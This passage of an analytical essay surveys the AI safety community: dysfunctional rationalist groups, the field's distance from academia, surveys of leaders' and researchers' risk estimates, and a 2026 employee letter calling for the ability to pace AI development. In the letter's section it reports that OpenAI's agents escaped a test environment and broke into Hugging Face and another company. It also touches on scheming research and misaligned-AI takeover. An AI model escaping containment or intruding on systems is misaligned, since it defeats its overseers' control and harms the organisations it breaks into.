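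Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people who had been associated with such groups and also spoke to people familiar with the community's early years. The interviewees included Brennan's former partners and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. These ties led people to speak unusually candidly, but might also have made it harder for Brennan to be harsh.

Brennan blames several conditions that reinforced one another. Yudkowsky's Sequences seem to promise readers an art of thinking that can make them brilliant, happy and important to humanity's future. This attracts some people in serious trouble, such as those with mental illness or no money for rent, who find it hardest to leave a bad group. Rationalists also admire people who act on ideas they accept, even when this means breaking ordinary rules. That can work well, and Brennan credits rationalists with being right early about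 COVID-19, but it is dangerous when the idea is wrong.

Isolation removed the usual checks. Leverage researchers lived together and mostly dated colleagues, and the organisation supplied meals, transport and help in a crisis, so ties to outsiders faded. Its teams kept their research secret even from one another, so the healthier teams could not correct the rest. At Black Lotus, when someone objected to the leader's behaviour, he would sometimes ask several followers to talk to them, then send the one follower who sided with him even if three others sided with the objector.

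How members spent their days also mattered. In the troubled groups, they spent hours in tense conversations about psychology and each other's motives. One person remembered ten-hour discussions of whether eating the last chip had betrayed one's comrades. Members of Benton House, an early rationalist group house, believed just as firmly in saving the world, but they learned to drive and got programming jobs. At Leverage, teams with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, coped better than those that analysed their members' minds. Brennan attributes the difference to external tasks, which expose false beliefs, for example when a program fails to run.

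The stakes of AI made all this worse. Someone who expects extinction, wants to help and can't get a job in AI safety may join any group that offers a part in the work, or submit to endless attempts to fix his own mind. Most applicants to fellowships such as MATS are turned down, though these extreme outcomes are rare. Brennan advises rationalists to give newcomers realistic expectations about getting AI safety jobs and to stop treating people who can't get one as pointless.

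Brennan describes the wider community as "remarkably functional", with much more mutual support than manipulation. That judgement rests on Brennan's own long membership, and interviews about troubled groups could not establish it. No figures show whether rationalists form such groups more often than other people do, and one interviewee suspected that rationalists' failures are merely more interesting. The account of the Zizians is the least secure because the group has no former members to interview. Brennan calls it speculative, yet is certain that a belief in always escalating against threats caused the violence.

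A related problem is that a victim of harassment may share a house, an employer and friends with the accused. One man in the Berkeley portraits hesitated to mention even sexual assault, because he feared how people would react if he expressed himself clumsily. After *Time* published seven women's accounts in 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism said its community health team, which handles complaints, had already acted on some of the cases. A trustee of the charity that then housed the Centre resigned that month and apologised for his own conduct. The Center for Applied Rationality had earlier published an account of its mistakes in dealing with the leader of Black Lotus. Complaints are confidential, so outsiders can rarely judge whether such responses were adequate.

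### Research outside universities

Eight of McLean's interviewees thought AI safety was too insular, and two of them wanted closer contact with universities. Transformer interviewed researchers inside and outside academia about this distance. David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, said most academics had until recently dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

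Researchers have practical reasons to work outside academia. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than any university department can afford. American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, compared three months at the frontier to three years anywhere else. To a researcher who expects AGI within two years, writing for journals can look like a waste of time. Peer review in computer science also works poorly, because overworked reviewers increasingly pass papers to ChatGPT.

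Other reasons are less persuasive. Krueger said researchers outside universities usually told him that they were too busy, did not know how to write a machine-learning paper, or already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Being busy is a fair excuse, but the last reason is not, because outside reviewers are useful partly for raising objections that the author's friends never would.

Working apart has caused some visible problems. Specialists in language technology complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network produces its answers, keep reinventing existing methods. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with the ape-language research of 50 years ago. They warned that a close-knit set of authors who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into what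 a model does, as earlier scientists had with apes. These critics take scheming seriously and want better evidence for it.

Researchers who leave universities may still face constraints. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, legal and communications staff closely reviewed papers before publication, mostly out of concern for how the papers would look. A former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers. Nonprofits don't have this kind of review, but most depend on a small group of donors.

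Several of Transformer's readers thought the criticism was out of date. They pointed out that most MATS fellows publish at a main conference, that the British government's institute had offered academics £15 million in grants, and that BlueDot advertises for students on LinkedIn. One asked whether academia would do better in a fair comparison. Another, who runs an AI safety programme, agreed with the article and thought the field's start-up mentality left too little time to check assumptions.

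Conference records support part of the readers' case. Silva counted 2,182 safety papers at academic venues between 2020 and 2025, so a good deal of the work goes through peer review. But 97.1% of those papers appeared at conferences on machine learning or language technology, and only 63 at the three conferences devoted to AI ethics. A safety researcher may therefore get reviews from other computer scientists but none from sociologists. Silva started with papers that conferences had accepted, so the count doesn't measure how much other research appears only on forums.

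Transformer found discussions on the forums quicker and more detailed than in most traditional venues. However, a researcher who wants to join the AI Alignment Forum must first win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. To keep the speed while relying less on reputation, Navaie proposes that researchers publish the materials behind their claims and disclose attempts to break those claims, so that people who don't know them can check the work.

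### Deference and small samples

Four of the 17 people McLean interviewed thought members of the field did too little thinking for themselves. One of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many defer without realising it. Brennan reports a similar habit among effective altruists, who have often criticised it. But agreement alone does not prove deference, because people who examine the same evidence independently should often reach the same conclusion.

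Shared mistakes would be better evidence. Alex Turner, another interviewee, said that *Superintelligence* was wrong to treat reward-seeking as an inherent result of reinforcement learning. If he is right, and dozens of researchers repeat the book's claim in nearly the same words, they probably copied it without checking it. Similarly, if a famous researcher announces a gloomier forecast without giving new reasons, and other people's forecasts become gloomier within weeks, those people are probably following the researcher. An organiser could also collect anonymous estimates from new fellows before they meet anyone, and again at the end of the programme. If the estimates drift towards the mentors' views, the organiser could ask the fellows which argument changed their minds and what would change them back.

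The extent of deference affects how much their agreement is worth. Suppose *n* people each estimate the chance of a catastrophe, their estimates are equally reliable, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the correlation between people's estimates is 0.2, 17 people provide about as much information as four independent judges, and 1,000 provide only about as much as five. Reading the same few books would raise the correlation, just as copying a leader would, so even people who never defer to others might add little to one another's estimates.

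Interviews with ten or 20 people can reveal what happens, but they are a poor way to measure how often it happens. If a fifth of Berkeley's researchers hide their doubts about an employer, ten randomly chosen interviewees have an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in 20 does so, the chance is still 40%, and that person's account would read the same in either case. Even if McLean had drawn his sample at random and asked everyone the same question, eight complaints of insularity among 17 people would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 26% to 69%.

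The studies are not fully independent. McLean interviewed Elmore, who had asked for an ethnography in 2019. McLean also interviewed Krueger and Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, where McLean worked, and Transformer quotes both men as well. Two accounts that describe the field as insular may therefore partly reflect the opinions of the same people.

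## What people in AI safety want done now

People who agree that AI could cause a catastrophe may disagree about which one to prevent. An AI system with the wrong goals could seize power, or a few people could use an obedient system to seize it. Terrorists could use AI to design a disease. Some people also worry about the welfare of AI systems, which might one day have experiences that matter morally. A researcher can work on only one or two of these problems, and must also decide whether to look for a technical fix, press for laws or try to slow AI down.

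### How leaders would divide the effort

The most detailed recent evidence comes from a survey of people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leading figures in AI safety and related work. The organisers ran the survey in February 2026, before the event, and *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of the 59 people who agreed to publication.

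The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. The mean was higher, at 34%, because nine of the 59 respondents gave 70% or more. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. They cover more than the risk that AI will kill everyone. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another thought mostly of disasters such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation, which the question allowed because it did not mention AI.

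The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, and the middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more danger, but the correlation was weak (−0.25) and, in a group of 59, could be due to chance.

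The organisers then asked whether the community should give each of several risks more or fewer resources than it gets now ("on the current margin"). Answers ran from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more".

| Problem | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship | +0.78 |
| "Better futures", or making the long-term future good as well as avoiding disaster | +0.51 |
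| Misaligned AI taking over | −0.14 |

On the first problem, 43 of the 59 wanted more effort or much more. The small negative average for misaligned AI is less certain. If answers typically differed from the average by about a point, the margin of error would be roughly a quarter of a point either way, so the true average could easily be zero. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. The organisers did not ask for reasons, but someone who expects AGI in 2040 might think researchers have time to make it obedient and worry more about who will control it.

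Respondents could also pick, from a list of 14, up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%, or about nine people. That is surprisingly low for a field in which more than half the staff of dedicated organisations do technical research, but respondents may have passed over it because it already has so many staff. They could think technical research essential and still want additional money to go to lobbying.

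In comments on the survey, one respondent wanted less spent on AI-assisted bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it. The same person thought the community could not leave the risk of dictatorship to those agencies, because they were a likely source of it. Another wanted more work on whether AI systems can feel, because it seemed the most confused of the outstanding questions. A third would have added slowing or halting AI as a separate category and marked it "much more". Without that category, the published averages do not show how many attendees wanted a slowdown.

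In memos to one another, attendees broadly agreed that the field lacked talented people more than money. They disagreed about whether current models are already misaligned in ways that would be disastrous in more capable ones. They also disagreed about using AI systems to do alignment research, which some considered a workable strategy and others little more than building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

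### Whom the Summit left out

A commenter, Jan, objected to calling these answers the views of AI safety's leaders. In his account, the organisers invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, gave them memos in which prominent members argued for those ideas, polled them, and then reported that leaders agreed. Several widely read memos had called for more work on the problem of people using AI to seize power, which went on to get the highest score. Jan guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

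An organiser accepted that the event selected for concern about existential risk, but thought Jan overstated the influence of the memos. The organisers recommended some memos at first, but soon began ranking them by attendees' votes. Memos about the dangers of obedient AI did well in those votes, and some of the organisers' own recommendations did worse. The organiser also thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos, but did not have full data.

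The votes don't show whether the memos made people keen on work against human takeovers, because people may vote for a memo that has just persuaded them. Comparing early and late answers would be more informative. If people who replied before the memos circulated were just as keen as those who replied later, the memos had little effect on their views. If the early respondents were much less keen, this would be a small example of the process sociologists describe, in which a network's leading members set its priorities.

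Another commenter named five groups that the invitations might have missed:

- people around MIRI
- the campaigners of PauseAI
- academic machine-learning researchers
- people who study how many AI systems and human institutions will interact
- people around Anthropic, who are more favourable to racing ahead

An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five groups were decently represented. The commenter cared less about numbers than about whether the organisers had invited each group's strongest critics of the majority view, and guessed that the Summit would be middling in this respect. Another reader pointed out that people who think AGI is far off seldom become AI safety leaders, and that people who worry about present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend.

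Jan also thought attendees had understood "on the current margin" in two ways. Some may have imagined a growing budget and asked for more of everything, while others may have imagined a fixed budget, in which more for one problem means less for another. Suppose the field spends $50 of every $100 on misaligned AI and $10 on preventing human takeovers. A respondent who imagines a fixed budget and prefers $45 and $15 would answer "less" for misaligned AI, even though she wants to spend three times as much on it as on preventing human takeovers.

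The ambiguity makes it hard to say whether attendees wanted less work on misaligned AI in absolute terms. The comparison between problems is more reliable, because under either reading respondents could give a higher score to the problem they thought more neglected. The safest conclusion is that in February 2026 this group thought human takeovers were more neglected than misaligned AI, though the scores cannot show which they feared more. They answered five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which might have changed some minds about misalignment.

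### What other AI researchers expect and fear

Most AI researchers don't work on AI safety, and they give much lower estimates of the danger than those who do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The table also includes the Summit.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
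|---|---|---|---|
| 59 Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no date | 5% | 16.2% |
| People who came to the Harvard event | Nearly the same question as in 2023 | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The Harvard audience was more pessimistic than the Summit's leaders, although the two groups were asked different questions. Neither group is typical, since one gave up an evening to hear about AI risk and the other builds careers on it. Expectations about AGI differ as sharply. One reader of the Summit results noted that, in the 2023 survey, the middle half of respondents' dates for a 50% chance of full automation ranged from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Full automation is a stricter threshold than the Summit's 90% of jobs, but that difference is unlikely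 to explain a gap of decades.

A newer survey suggests that few AI researchers worry most about extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, then misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. The team, based at University College London, published these results in March 2026 but collected the answers in June and July 2024, so they don't cover researchers' reactions to later systems.

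The team emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers on a preprint site. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the share who started the questionnaire. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. It is hard to know how the rest would have answered.

The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers into 51 categories. Another 4.0% of answers fell under "alignment and control", which many people in AI safety would count as the same worry. Adding the categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment brings the total to at most 12%. The true total could be lower because one answer could go into as many as three categories and some of those answers had little to do with catastrophe. But the team also combined categories to report that nearly 25% of answers concerned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical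 use. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn’t tell the full story" because a larger group worried about alignment or control.

Even with perfect sorting, this 3% couldn't be compared with the 5% from 2023, because the 3% is a share of people and the 5% is the probability that the median person gave. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5%, three of them might worry most about extinction and the other 97 about something they can already see, such as faked videos. A survey of greatest worries would then report 3%, and a survey of probabilities would report 5%. If all 100 raised their estimate to 20% but kept the same greatest worry, the first survey would still report 3%. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may also worry about it most, because so much would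 be lost.

Each type of question also biases the answers. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions were framed from the viewpoint of people who fear extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. O'Donovan and colleagues also object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as prophets and hides their uncertainty. Their own question doesn't suggest an answer, but it allows only one worry and favours whatever comes to mind first. Asking the same researchers both questions, in random order, would show how many give extinction a sizeable probability without naming it as their main concern.

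### Where safety researchers differ from other experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out what explains these differences. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses. Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
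|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

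Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. These views are compatible, since a person can think a danger is exaggerated but still worth some attention.

Safety researchers were the most willing to consider the welfare of AI systems, but the idea also had some support outside the field, and 57% of all respondents agreed with it. When asked how fast to build AGI, 42% of respondents chose "eventually, but not soon", 23% wanted it as fast as possible and 7% never. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", so they were not asking for a permanent ban.

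The column for safety researchers needs caution because the sample included only ten, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Apparently only seven of them answered this part, since every average in the column is a multiple of one-seventh.

Field sorts experts into those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. He found that people who knew less about AI safety's concepts were more likely to see AI as a tool, and he suggests that many sceptics have not met the arguments. In his summary, he writes that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a system reason to resist shutdown, but in his detailed results, 21% knew the concept well or fairly well and 37% knew at least a little about it.

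The link between knowledge and concern was also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, and no clear relation to the belief that researchers should be concerned. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, which would also produce this negative correlation. Field also randomly assigned each participant to read one of four short passages. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't discuss extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the hope that explaining the arguments will change sceptics' minds.

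### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

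The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the developers as asking for the ability to slow down if necessary, though not for anyone to slow down yet. The tools for this might include ways for governments to check what is happening in each other's data centres, since a country that slows down needs to know that its rivals are doing the same.

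Companies face a similar problem, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would each prefer that both slow down rather than both race. Each still does better by racing, because it takes the other's customers if the other slows and avoids an even greater loss if the other races. Both therefore race and end up with the outcome they like less. An outside authority that binds both companies can remove the problem. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a company may also slow down for its own sake. Sam Altman, for example, said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

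On the first day, 1,134 people signed the statement, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The number passed 1,200 the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement.

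The blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, includes one reader's estimate of how many staff signed the letter.

| Company | Signatories | Staff listed on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These percentages are a poor measure of opinion inside the companies. The staff counts include people in sales and accounts, the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior employees, and many people may never have heard of the letter before it appeared. The letter also doesn't measure opinion among people in AI safety, because many signatories work on making AI more capable. It does show that worry about losing control of AI had spread well beyond safety staff.

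The signatories wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival required a coordinated slowdown. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Their colleague viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wanted the option to exist because preparing it would take time. All four could sign because the letter's demands are so modest. They could cooperate on "pace" without agreeing on what it required, much as people do with "safety" in Wang's account.

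Readers disagreed about whether the letter would work. One argued that employees' letters succeed when they put pressure on management, as OpenAI's staff did when they wanted Altman back. The same reader added that physicists had little influence over nuclear weapons despite having built them. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that public signals from credible people make it easier for officials to justify acting.

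Some of the letter's intended audience may be receptive. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey on AI and national security, found that 61% of respondents thought the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe was already at or above the most they would accept to keep pursuing American leadership in AI. But one respondent expected deployment to keep taking priority over safety, so officials who see the danger may not expect to act on it.

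### Working in the laboratories or campaigning against them

Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed the letter as progress but criticised it almost clause by clause. The opening says a better future thanks to AI is "not guaranteed". Soares thought this was a strange way to describe a dispute between experts who put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2 to 20% and others who put it above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. He wanted the letter to say that society might need the option to stop before automated research got out of control.

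thezvi preferred Soares's wording but defended the authors' choice, because "stop" would have cost them many signatures. That is probably true, given what viemccoy wrote. Whether it was a good bargain depends on what happens next. If officials build the tools and then use them, mild wording will have been worth it. If they conclude from the letter that the industry has the problem in hand, Soares will have been right to complain.

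People in AI safety disagree more sharply about where to work. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a prominent researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic. *The moral critic of the AI industry* reports that Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, responded with one word, "Sellout". In an earlier interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she said she wanted an indefinite global pause on developing AI more advanced than today's.

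People who join the laboratories usually answer that advanced AI is coming anyway, that someone careful should be involved, and that one company can't stop the race by leaving it. The last point doesn't answer Elmore, who is asking for a global halt. She and many of the letter's signatories agree that governments have to act together. They disagree about whether the danger is already great enough to justify stopping, and whether a person who fears the technology should help build it in the meantime.

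Some people who share the campaigners' fears still criticize them. In the forum discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, one writer was unsure whether a pause was a good idea and distrusted anyone who was more than 90% certain of disaster. The same writer thought street protests made the cause look ridiculous to people who knew little about it. Polls taken before and after a protest could test that guess. The Summit's attendees listed advocacy among the sub-fields that most needed money, but they may have meant quiet work with legislators more than protests.

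The case for working inside AI companies is also hard to support with evidence. Employees who say they make their companies safer would need to point to a decision that required a sacrifice from the company and that it would not have made without them. OpenAI did make a sacrifice when it paused training, but according to Altman, the pause would not have happened without a break-in at other companies.
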